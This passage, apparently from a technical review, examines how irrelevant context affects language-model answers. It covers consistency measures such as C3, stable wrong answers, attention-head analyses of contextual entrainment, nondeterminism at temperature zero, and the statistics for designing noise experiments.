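| BigBird | 62.4 / 73.0 | 78.9% / 60.4% | 18.4 / 22.6 | 58.8% / 53.0% |
| Longformer | 28.1 / 36.9 | 81.4% / 68.4% | 23.2 / 17.3 | 53.5% / 50.2% |
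| RoBERTa | 79.5 / 87.7 | 76.6% / 65.1% | 11.7 / 20.7 | 59.4% / 51.7% |
| ALBERT | 44.2 / 53.4 | 80.5% / 71.4% | 35.0 / 15.8 | 38.8% / 34.8% |
| DistilBERT | 93.4 / 90.8 | 67.9% / 61.7% | 20.8 / 22.7 | 66.9% / 62.3% |

Every system kept more of its answers on known questions than on unknown ones. But the split between known and unknown is unreliable when a system mostly guesses. ALBERT answered 22.7% of MedMCQA correctly without a passage, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its "known" questions must be lucky guesses, and its consistency on them is nearly as low as on the rest.

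The systems that wrote free-form answers are harder to judge because the scoring required an exact match. GPT-4 scored only 13.4% on SQuAD even with the correct passage, and it repeated its answer on 0.6% of unknown questions when given an irrelevant passage. Those figures probably reflect changes in wording more than changes in the answers. The distractor test requires access to a model's probabilities, so it was not run on the GPT models.

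### Does resistance to distractors go with consistency?

Shaier and colleagues write in their introduction that systems less susceptible to noise are more consistent when given irrelevant context, but in their abstract they write that such systems are "not necessarily more consistent".

Their results support the abstract. On unknown SciQ questions, Longformer lost less accuracy to the distractor than BigBird and kept more of its answers. On unknown MedMCQA questions, Longformer again lost less accuracy, but BigBird kept more of its answers.

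Ranking the six systems in the table by points lost and by consistency gives very similar orders for known SciQ questions (a rank correlation of 0.94) and moderately similar orders for unknown SciQ and known MedMCQA questions (0.66 each). For unknown MedMCQA questions, the order largely reverses (−0.75). Six systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the reversal is enough to reject the version stated in the introduction.

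*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes a similar test that compares factual accuracy without documents and with documents that do not contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30–40% in relative terms, and training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. The prompt may have contributed to the loss. It included four worked examples whose documents did support the answer, which could have led the model to expect the same of the documents in the test question.

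### Neutral sentences before the question

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses stability to estimate which answers are correct. Its method, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), adds a sentence before the question. GPT-4.1 writes these sentences, which have 5 to 15 words, stay on the question's topic, and should neither support nor contradict any answer. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace might begin with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

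The model answers each question 30 times without a prefix and 30 times with varied prefixes, and C3 compares the two sets of answers. The main experiment covers six benchmarks and 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the sentences were neutral by comparing the number of correct answers with and without them on a set of statistics questions. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models in this check. This rules out a strong overall bias, but they acknowledge that it does not prove every sentence neutral.

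### The distance between two batches of answers

C3 is one minus a distance between the two spreads of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This makes it a measure of distribution consistency. The distance is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For short answers, it depends on how often two answers match when we draw them at random from the same batch or from different batches:

MMD² = agreement within clean batch + agreement within prefixed batch − 2 × agreement between batches

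C3 = 1 − MMD² / 2

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. Without a prefix, it answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. With prefixes, it answers "Canberra" 40% of the time and "Sydney" 60% of the time.

- Within the clean batch, two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Within the prefixed batch, the figure is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.
- Between the batches, it is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

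MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 0.88 = 0.32, and C3 is 0.84. That seems high for a model whose usual answer has switched from right to wrong. The simpler distance from the Elway example, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.40 here and would give a consistency of 0.60, so scores based on different distances are not comparable.

The published formula also avoids pairing an answer with itself, which raises the score in this example to about 0.85 with 30 answers per batch. With this correction, MMD² averages zero when the prefixes have no effect, so there is no noise floor to subtract, although the score for any one question still varies by chance.

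A larger problem is that the formula gives a high score to steady guessing. If a model spreads its answers evenly over four options in both batches, all three agreement rates are 0.25 and C3 is 1. If all sixty answers to an open question are different, all three rates are zero and C3 is also 1.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score that uses only the agreement between batches. It would be 0.44 for the Canberra example, 0.25 for the guesser and 0 for sixty different answers. A model scores well only if it gives the same answer consistently and the prefixes do not change that answer.

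Some of the published results fit the simpler score better than the formula. On SimpleQA, the average gap between C3 and accuracy was only 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B, while the gap between its stated confidence and accuracy was about 0.85. If the model was overconfident, as Wu and colleagues find models usually are, its accuracy was at most about 15% and its average C3 at most about 0.20. The formula then requires an MMD² of at least 1.6. But the model's clean answers agreed with each other at most about 35% of the time, which limits MMD² to 1.35. Either the formula or the scores must differ from what the paper describes.

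### How well C3 separates right answers from wrong ones

Wu and colleagues measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick at random one question that the model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong, AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

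The main rival is plain resampling, which asks the same question repeatedly and measures how often the answers agree. These are the averages over the 16 models:

| Benchmark | Plain resampling | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.722 |
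| MMLU high school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 has a higher average than resampling on every benchmark. On SVAMP, C3 puts the two questions in the right order about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for resampling. On the statistics questions, both methods do only slightly better than chance.

The advantage does not hold for every model. C3 did better for 15 of the 16 models on SVAMP and for 12 on statistics. On SimpleQA, it did worse than resampling for GPT-4.1 (0.742 compared with 0.762).

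C3 also uses sixty answers per question, while resampling apparently used thirty. Sixty clean answers would make the comparison fairer. The gain might be small, though, because Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about twenty answers.

The type of prefix made some difference. On SimpleQA, AUROC was 0.823 with sentences from GPT-4.1 and 0.833 with sentences from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. With random web text of about the same length, it was 0.801, barely above the 0.792 for resampling. The simpler score based on agreement between batches had an AUROC of 0.813.

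Wu and colleagues report another baseline that rewords the question instead of adding a sentence. On SVAMP, its AUROC is exactly 0.020 below that of resampling for all 16 models. Separate measurements would not all differ by the same amount, so this baseline is unreliable, which is also a reason for some caution about the other results.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

This approach fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as the poor result on statistics shows. In one question, a city raises every appraised house value by $5,000, and the model must give the new standard deviation. The answer is still $23,000, because adding the same amount to every value does not change the spread. A model that always adds the $5,000 will answer $28,000 with or without a neutral sentence, and C3 will be high. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of such stable mistakes in the statistics set. The prompt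 also asked for a single letter, so the models could not work through the problem in their answers.

Stronger models also make stable mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including rewording it and adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They counted a case as consistent if the original answer and the answers to the variants scored at least 0.8 for agreement.

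| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| **Inconsistent** | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But checking only the inconsistent answers would miss 60% of the wrong ones, because answers were consistent in about nine tenths of all cases.

The paper also reports that 77.7% of the consistent mistakes were identical across all variants. This figure follows from the scoring, though the paper treats it as evidence of a deep-seated preference for the wrong answer. With four multiple-choice answers, one disagreement lowers the agreement score to 0.59, so all four must match to reach 0.8. The 77.7% is therefore the share of consistent mistakes that came from multiple-choice questions (942 of 1,213).

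For GPT-5.5, consistent mistakes were most common when the researchers added irrelevant text (9.7% of cases). Across both models, none of the 67 consistent mistakes with added text had identical answers, so by the same arithmetic all 67 came from the free-form questions. Those questions had the highest rate of consistent mistakes overall, which may explain the result even if the added text had no effect.

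How far a user can trust a consistent answer depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 people who asked OpenAI models science and math questions 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts, but when Ding compared the two models using a fixed prompt on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but not more accurate.

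Questions that invite a common misconception are also difficult. On TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for a score based on five sampled answers.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong, using Qwen and Llama models of several sizes. In larger models, mistakes that varied between samples were much rarer, but mistakes that stayed the same were not. A score based on agreement between answers detected the varying mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the unchanging ones with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The lower result is almost true by definition, since such a score cannot distinguish a wrong answer that never changes from a right answer that never changes.

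A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently made the same mistake on a question, Llama 3.1 70B also made that mistake consistently in only 9.6% of cases. The overlap may be larger for stronger models. In the financial test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 shared cases, more than three times as many as expected if their mistakes were independent. Some overlap is natural because some questions are hard for both models.

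### From one sentence to long inputs

C3 uses one-sentence prefixes, and there appears to be no published test of the method on long inputs as of December 2026, so its results may not carry over to them. In the pseudo-word experiment, adding ten tokens often affected different questions than adding 10,000 tokens did, so an answer that stays the same with a short prefix may still change in a long document.

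Plain resampling may work worse on long inputs. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, sampled eight answers per question from models such as GPT-4o on seven sets of long documents. They combined the answers by majority vote on one set and had GPT-4o choose the best answer on the others. This clearly improved results in only 3 of 56 pairings of model and dataset. They suggest that the samples share a bias toward certain positions in the input, so they tend to repeat the same error. If that is right, resampling an unchanged document would miss errors that moving the evidence could expose. However, the experiment tested whether combining answers improves them, not whether agreement predicts correctness.

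*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) presents the closest method for inputs with retrieved documents. The method is for systems that search several times while working out an answer. It reruns part of the process after rewording a search query, telling the model to doubt what it has found, or asking it to check its final answer. The confidence score is the share of reruns that reach the original answer. Its average AUROC was 0.82, over 5% better than earlier methods. Rewording a query can also change which evidence is retrieved, so disagreement between the reruns does not measure sensitivity to noise alone.

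Applying C3 itself to long inputs would take a lot of computation. At 100,000 tokens per input, the model would have to process six million tokens to give sixty answers to each question, unless the software can reuse its work on text that the inputs share. Putting the varied text after the document would allow more reuse than putting it before.

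## How irrelevant text changes an answer inside the model (2026)

Comparing a model's answers with and without irrelevant text shows which answers change, but not how the change happens. With open models, researchers can also read and edit the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each token's position, to which every layer of the model adds its results. Attention heads carry information between positions by reading the stream at earlier tokens and adding what they read to the stream at a later one. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, so irrelevant text can affect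 the answer only by changing the numbers there.

### The capital of Germany

*The Intrusion Pathway*, from November 2026, uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and puts different sentences in front of it. The logit for "Berlin" changes as follows:

| Kind of text | Text in front | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
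| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers names no rival capital, yet it lowers Berlin's logit almost as much as the false statement does.

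A lower logit does not necessarily change the answer. Over a larger set of factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 1.45 in Llama 3.1 8B, but its lead over the strongest competing answer shrank by only 0.28, because that answer's logit fell too. With irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens, the lead shrank by 1.20. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the short sentences raised the right answer's logit by an average of 0.52.

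### How earlier words reach the answer

The researchers first checked whether the added sentence disrupts what the model computes about Germany. Each layer has a component called an MLP that processes every position separately, and at "Germany" it adds information associated with the country. The irrelevant sentence left this information almost unchanged. The MLPs also added associated information at words such as "Computers".

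Some attention heads then copy earlier words to the last position. To test this, the researchers replaced what a head reads at one word with what it would read at another, keeping its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted toward the new word. Copying is strongest when the input repeats a pattern. For example, after "A B", a second "A" makes "B" more likely. When the researchers removed the first "A", 7–26% of the copying remained. A word like "Computers" can therefore reach the last position even if nothing in the question matches it.

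Some attention heads in the middle layers pick out answers stated in the added text. These heads gave about 1% of their attention to irrelevant text, compared with 19–27% to a stated answer. But irrelevant text still changed the output of the middle layers as a whole. Replacing these layers' attention output at the last position with that from the clean input restored 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but did not help in Qwen. In the other four models, the same replacement also removed 45–87% of the benefit of adding text that states the answer.

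### Finding the heads

To narrow the search, the researchers scored every head on pairs of clean and noisy inputs:

score = average of (attention to the added text × drop in the head's direct support for the right answer)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the added text and its contribution to Berlin's logit falls from 0.8 to 0.5, that pair adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the average. If its contribution rises, the pair counts as zero. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

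They then split each head's output into the part read from the added text and the part read from everything else. The part from the added text promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support mainly because the heads contributed less to it from the question itself.

The direct support from twenty selected heads fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but by only 0.06 in Llama. The direct effect of these heads therefore seems to explain little of the 1.45 drop in Llama's logit.

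### Restoring the lost accuracy

The researchers tried two repairs on four tasks: two sets of word problems with distractors, HotpotQA with extra paragraphs, and medical questions with extra abstracts. They measured

recovery = (repaired accuracy − noisy accuracy) / (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy)

On one set of word problems, Mistral 7B scored 66% on clean inputs, 38% with an irrelevant sentence added, and 51% after the second repair. The repair recovered 13 of the 28 percentage points lost, or 46%.

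The first repair replaces the residual stream at the last position with the one from the clean input for every token the model generates. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurs, because the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32 in Llama and similarly late in the other models. By then the model has almost finished computing the next token, so the replacement is close to supplying the clean answer directly. The repair also requires the clean input, which a user who needs the repair would not have.

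The second repair masks the context from about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, at the last position, so their attention goes to the remaining tokens. If a head had 30% of its attention on the context, its weights on the other tokens grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. This repair recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average without using the clean input. The researchers excluded heads that also help retrieve useful evidence. Masking twenty heads, including some of these, recovered only about 31%.

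The 57% average is uncertain because the recovery for the medical questions is 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% in the appendix. The lower figure would reduce the average to about 52%. The mask's benefit was also uneven. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%, but with four, accuracy stayed at 44%. On the simple factual questions, a ten-head mask raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only about 0.01, a tiny fraction of the drop. The mask may therefore help on the harder tasks for a reason other than the one the researchers propose.

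Recovery is also a net figure, and the researchers do not report how many individual answers the mask corrected or made wrong. In one test, an extra abstract raised the accuracy of Pythia 6.9B from 62% to 66%, and the mask then lowered it to 57%.

The analysis of heads covers only open models with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) or fewer, and most of the added texts were about 12 or 100 tokens long. In a check with up to 300 tokens, the drop in the logit leveled off at about 50 tokens. But in the pseudo-word experiment, GPT-5.4's losses on its worst questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, so the same heads may not explain what happens in long inputs.

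### Why only some answers flip

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, studied models that take images as well as text. They asked yes/no questions about pictures, such as whether an object is present, and added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence after the question. For each question, they measured the gap between the two answers:

margin = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means "yes". Adding the sentence changed the margins in a regular way:

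noisy margin ≈ a × clean margin + b

For the model LLaVA-1.5 7B on a set of 8,910 questions, a was 0.554 and b was −1.046. The text roughly halved each margin, then shifted it toward "no". Here are two examples, with probabilities that assume "yes" and "no" are the only options:

| Clean margin | Clean chance of "yes" | Noisy margin | Noisy chance of "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.554 × 1.5 − 1.046 = −0.215 | 45% | Flips to "no" |
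| 4.0 | 98% | 0.554 × 4.0 − 1.046 = 1.170 | 76% | Stays "yes" |

An answer flips when its clean margin is below 1.046 / 0.554, or about 1.89. The shift causes the flips, since halving a margin never changes its sign, but the halving lets the same shift flip more answers. Without the halving, only answers with clean margins below 1.05 would flip.

As expected, flips were most common where the clean margin was small. When the researchers divided the questions into three groups by margin size, 42.2% of answers flipped in the lowest group, 6.4% in the middle and 0.1% in the highest. Random disturbances would also flip close decisions most often, so this pattern alone does not confirm the formula. Better evidence comes from questions the researchers had not used to fit a and b. Reversing the formula on those questions reduced flips from 16.6% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, close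 to the clean accuracy of 86.1%.

However, the irrelevant sentence may not have caused most of these flips. A phrase before it described it as a caption "possibly related to the image", and that phrase alone, with no sentence after it, flipped 13.5% of answers. Adding the sentence raised this only to 16.5%. (The main results give 2.3% for what appears to be the same condition, a discrepancy the paper does not explain.)

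The position of the irrelevant text also mattered. When it came before the question, as in the pseudo-word experiment, only 3.7% of answers flipped and b was −0.041. In this case the formula predicts flips only for clean margins between 0 and 0.06, so it probably did not predict most of the flips.

The direction of the shift depended on the wording of the answers. When the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", b became positive and the irrelevant text pushed answers toward "True".

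The formula is less informative for multiple-choice questions, where the margin is the right option's lead over the best wrong one. On one such test, b was +0.26 for InternVL3 8B. The formula predicts that the added text would only correct mistakes, but accuracy fell by about 1 point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rescaling happens because added text competes with the original input for attention, but they do not present this as a full causal explanation.

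### Words the model has already seen

In an earlier paper, *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in its input, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" a more likely answer. Such tokens usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the input could multiply it by 10 to 100.

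To find the heads involved, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads an on/off switch. They trained the switches to widen the right answer's lead over the repeated word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads:

| | Logit of right answer | Logit of repeated word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
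| Distracting statement | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| Distracting statement, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

The repeated word gained more than 4 points, but the right answer still ranked first because it had started with such a large lead. Whether an answer flips therefore depends on the size of that lead as well as on entrainment.

The selected heads differed between kinds of question, so Niu and colleagues concluded that they were specific to each task, but later studies found more overlap. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) turned off a shared 2–4% of heads and roughly halved the tendency to favor whole sentences from the input. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points with distracting text but fell by 2.3 without it. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found that one set of 80 heads,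 selected across 19 kinds of question, worked about as well as sets selected for each kind.

The entrainment heads also appear to differ from the intrusion heads. None of Llama's top twenty intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads found for capital cities. Two random sets of those sizes would share no heads about half the time, so the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

Larger models do not necessarily show less entrainment. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from a 2023 family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, but the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

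### What each account explains

| Observed feature of flips | Contextual entrainment | *The Intrusion Pathway* | Margin account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new answer is a word from the added text | Yes | Partly | No |
| Text with no rival answer causes a mistake | No | Yes, in part | Describes the shift but not its cause |
| Only some questions flip | No | No | Yes |
| A wrong answer becomes right | Only if the text hints at the kind of answer | No | Only if the shift favors the right answer |
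| Short and long texts affect different questions | No | No | No |

Entrainment is a good explanation for the effect of hard distractors, because they often contain a plausible wrong answer for the model to repeat. It does not explain why made-up words would change a choice between options A and B, since the words promote neither option. *The Intrusion Pathway* offers a possible cause, which is that the question itself contributes less support for the right answer. But the paper's score ignores any head whose support for the right answer grows, so it cannot identify what turns wrong answers into right ones.

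The margin account fits the pseudo-word experiment's finding that a model's uncertainty predicts the size of a change but not its direction. It explains less well why strings of 10 and 10,000 tokens often affected different questions. If every text shifted all margins by the same rule, the questions closest to the tipping point would flip first each time. Some texts must also affect particular questions in ways that a single pair of values for a and b cannot capture.

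## How the experiments differ and how to design one

All these experiments compare clean inputs with noisy ones, but they share little else. In the table, "none needed" means the model could answer from the question alone.

| Experiment | What changed | Input length | Evidence in the input? | Unit of scoring | Consistency measure | Sampling variation controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | One irrelevant sentence added | A few sentences | Yes | Final number | Every variant right | No |
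| Shaier and colleagues (2024) | Passage from another question added | One passage | No | Answer given | Same answer as without a passage | Not needed for the multiple-choice systems |
| Yu and colleagues (2025) | Evidence moved or reordered, or hard distractors added | Up to 128,000 tokens | Yes | Complete list | Same result in every version | No |
| Cao and colleagues (2025) | Number and order of search results | 5 to 100 documents | Sometimes | Right or wrong, or word overlap | Share of results that get no worse; spread across orders | No |
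| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Documents, chats or hard distractors added | Usually over 12,000 tokens | In the document benchmarks | Benchmark average | None | No |
| Gao and colleagues (2026) | Share of hard distractors | 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | Yes | Right or wrong | None | No |
| Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) | Meaningless or unrelated text added | 10 to 10,000 tokens | None needed | Success rate over 20 answers | Instability and Worst-tail Degradation | Yes |
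| Wu and colleagues (2026) | One neutral sentence added | One sentence | None needed | Spread of 30 answers | Distance between two spreads | Yes |
| *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) | Short irrelevant text added | Up to about 300 tokens | In some tasks | Logit or accuracy | None | Not needed for logits |

### Why the average drops differ

The average score falls most when the noise pushes answers in one direction, as hard distractors often do. Made-up words don't favor any answer, so the gains and losses they cause largely cancel. Meaningless text still sometimes moves the average. In the experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA.

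Reasoning can also greatly affect how many points a model loses to noise. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b lost only 2.1 points to pseudo-words at its lowest reasoning effort. In the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, it reasoned at length and lost 20.7 points to Shakespeare. The scores with noise were fairly close, at 61.3% and 57.6%, so the Shakespeare may have cut the reasoning short and removed the 15 points that reasoning had added. The length and kind of added text also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

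Results also depend on the model's age. Irrelevant sentences in school problems badly hurt the performance of code-davinci-002 in 2023 but barely affected the newer o4-mini. Scoring matters as well. Noise can more easily spoil an answer that lists eight items than a choice among four letters, and a harmonic mean gives extra weight to the lowest scores.

Testing only questions the model has already answered correctly can make its score drop even without added noise. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If a researcher keeps only the questions it got right once and asks them again unchanged, the score will fall from 100% to about 80%. Researchers can avoid this by using one noise-free run to choose the questions and another as the baseline.

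### Building the noisy inputs

A researcher first has to show that the noise doesn't change the correct answer. The best way is to design the noise so that it can't, as in logic problems whose added rules cannot affect the conclusion. For ordinary prose, the researcher can ask people to answer the noisy questions without telling them which sentences were added. If a distractor misleads several of them, it may have changed the correct answer. A language model can screen the distractors first, but it shouldn't be the model under test, because that model might reject the distractors that mislead it.

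The next step is to match the length. A fair test compares a hard distractor with neutral text that has the same number of tokens, but the token count of a text depends on the model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang counted tokens with gpt-oss-120b's tokenizer, so a string of 10,000 tokens may have been longer or shorter for the other seven models. This makes comparisons between models less precise, but it doesn't affect comparisons between a model's own clean and noisy results.

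A noise test can borrow controls from research on bias in medical AI. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how to test whether an AI agent's medical decisions depend on the patient's race, sex or insurance. It keeps the medical details fixed and changes only a one-line description of the patient, which always has the same number of words. Its controls include an identical copy of the input, a sham attribute and a rare word. In a noise test, an identical copy can measure ordinary variation between runs, and a trivial edit can measure how much answers change when the text is altered at all.

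The evidence can be placed at a fixed or random position in the input. A fixed position isolates the effect of the noise at that position, while random positions give a typical result. If positions are random, the evidence should still sit at the same depth in the versions being compared, so that position and content don't change together. Zhang, Huang and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each position and testing at least one position away from both ends, because an average can hide a collapse in accuracy in the middle of the input.

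Each question also needs several noise samples, since a single string or distractor may have an unusual effect. Suppose a question has M samples and the model answers q times with each. The measured success rate then has variance

v / M + w / (Mq)

where v is the variance of the success rate between samples and w is the average variance of a single answer within a sample. With 20 answers in total, the second term is the same however the researcher divides them, while the first is smallest with 20 samples and one answer each. Repeated answers to the same sample are worthwhile if the researcher wants to know which samples cause trouble. All models should get the same samples, and the same number of them.

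### Why identical inputs give different answers

The last requirement is to run the clean input more than once, because a model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero. Many researchers skip this step because a temperature of zero should make the outputs identical.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Every later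 token may then differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how common this is. The model Qwen3-235B answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to say Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this kind of software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

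Hardware and batch size have a similar effect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about three of the 30 questions. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced the standard deviations to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

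A third source of variation, which matters especially for long inputs, is that servers often save time by reusing calculations when several requests begin with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compares a compressed Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 500 school math problems with and without this reuse. Each method gave identical answers when rerun, but the two methods produced different text for 45.4% of the problems. Only 12 results changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only with reuse and three only without it.

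If the same long distractor precedes every question, the server may reuse its calculations for most of the noisy input but little of the clean one, which can interfere with a noise test. Running clean and noisy inputs in mixed order, instead of all the clean ones first, at least prevents changes in server load from coinciding with the switch from clean to noisy inputs. Researchers who run their own models can also turn reuse off.

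Even if a model gives the same output on every run, a trivial edit may still change its answer when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. In the same paper's test on multi-step tasks, reuse changed the chosen token at 14 of 33 positions where the top two scores were 0.03 to 0.1 apart, and at none of 8,038 positions where they were more than 3 apart. For a model with no variation between runs, the rerun baseline is zero, so a trivial edit is the more informative control.

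The rerun baseline has to come from the same model, questions and settings as the noise test, because disagreement between identical runs can vary with each of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran identical cases repeatedly on six models, and the share of pairs of runs with different decisions ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. For their main model, it was 8.7% overall but ranged from 2.2% to 17.9% depending on the kind of decision. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement.

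### A worked comparison

Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly on clean inputs. With noise, 30 of those answers become wrong and 20 others become right, leaving 290 correct. Accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, but 50 answers (10%) change between right and wrong.

McNemar's test asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 450 results that stayed the same. If the noise has no overall effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With b losses and c gains, the statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it, is

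(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2.0

The p-value is about 0.16, meaning that if losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The usual threshold is 0.05, so this is weak evidence that accuracy really fell.

The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation, which treats the flips as 50 coin tosses, gives a p-value of 0.20. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 flips and a corrected formula otherwise. With modern computers, there is little reason to use anything but the exact version. The choice can matter even in large samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, where the approximate p-value is 0.049 and the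 exact one is 0.054.

Five hundred questions are too few to detect a two-point drop reliably. By the formula that Kotawala uses, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop d, when a share f of results flip, is

7.85 × (f − d²) / d² = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950

When more answers flip, a drop in accuracy is harder to detect, so an unstable model needs a larger test. Testing many kinds of noise also produces false alarms. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how the order of multiple-choice options affects answers, makes 36 comparisons on each benchmark. At a threshold of 0.05, about two would look significant by chance. The study corrects for this and reports the numbers of questions "broken" and "fixed" separately.

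McNemar's test checks for a change in accuracy, so a high p-value doesn't show that answers are stable. If all 500 results flipped, 250 from right to wrong and 250 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero. To judge how many flips the noise caused, the researcher needs the flip rate between two clean runs. If 10% of results flip when noise is added and 8% flip between clean runs, the noise accounts for only about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

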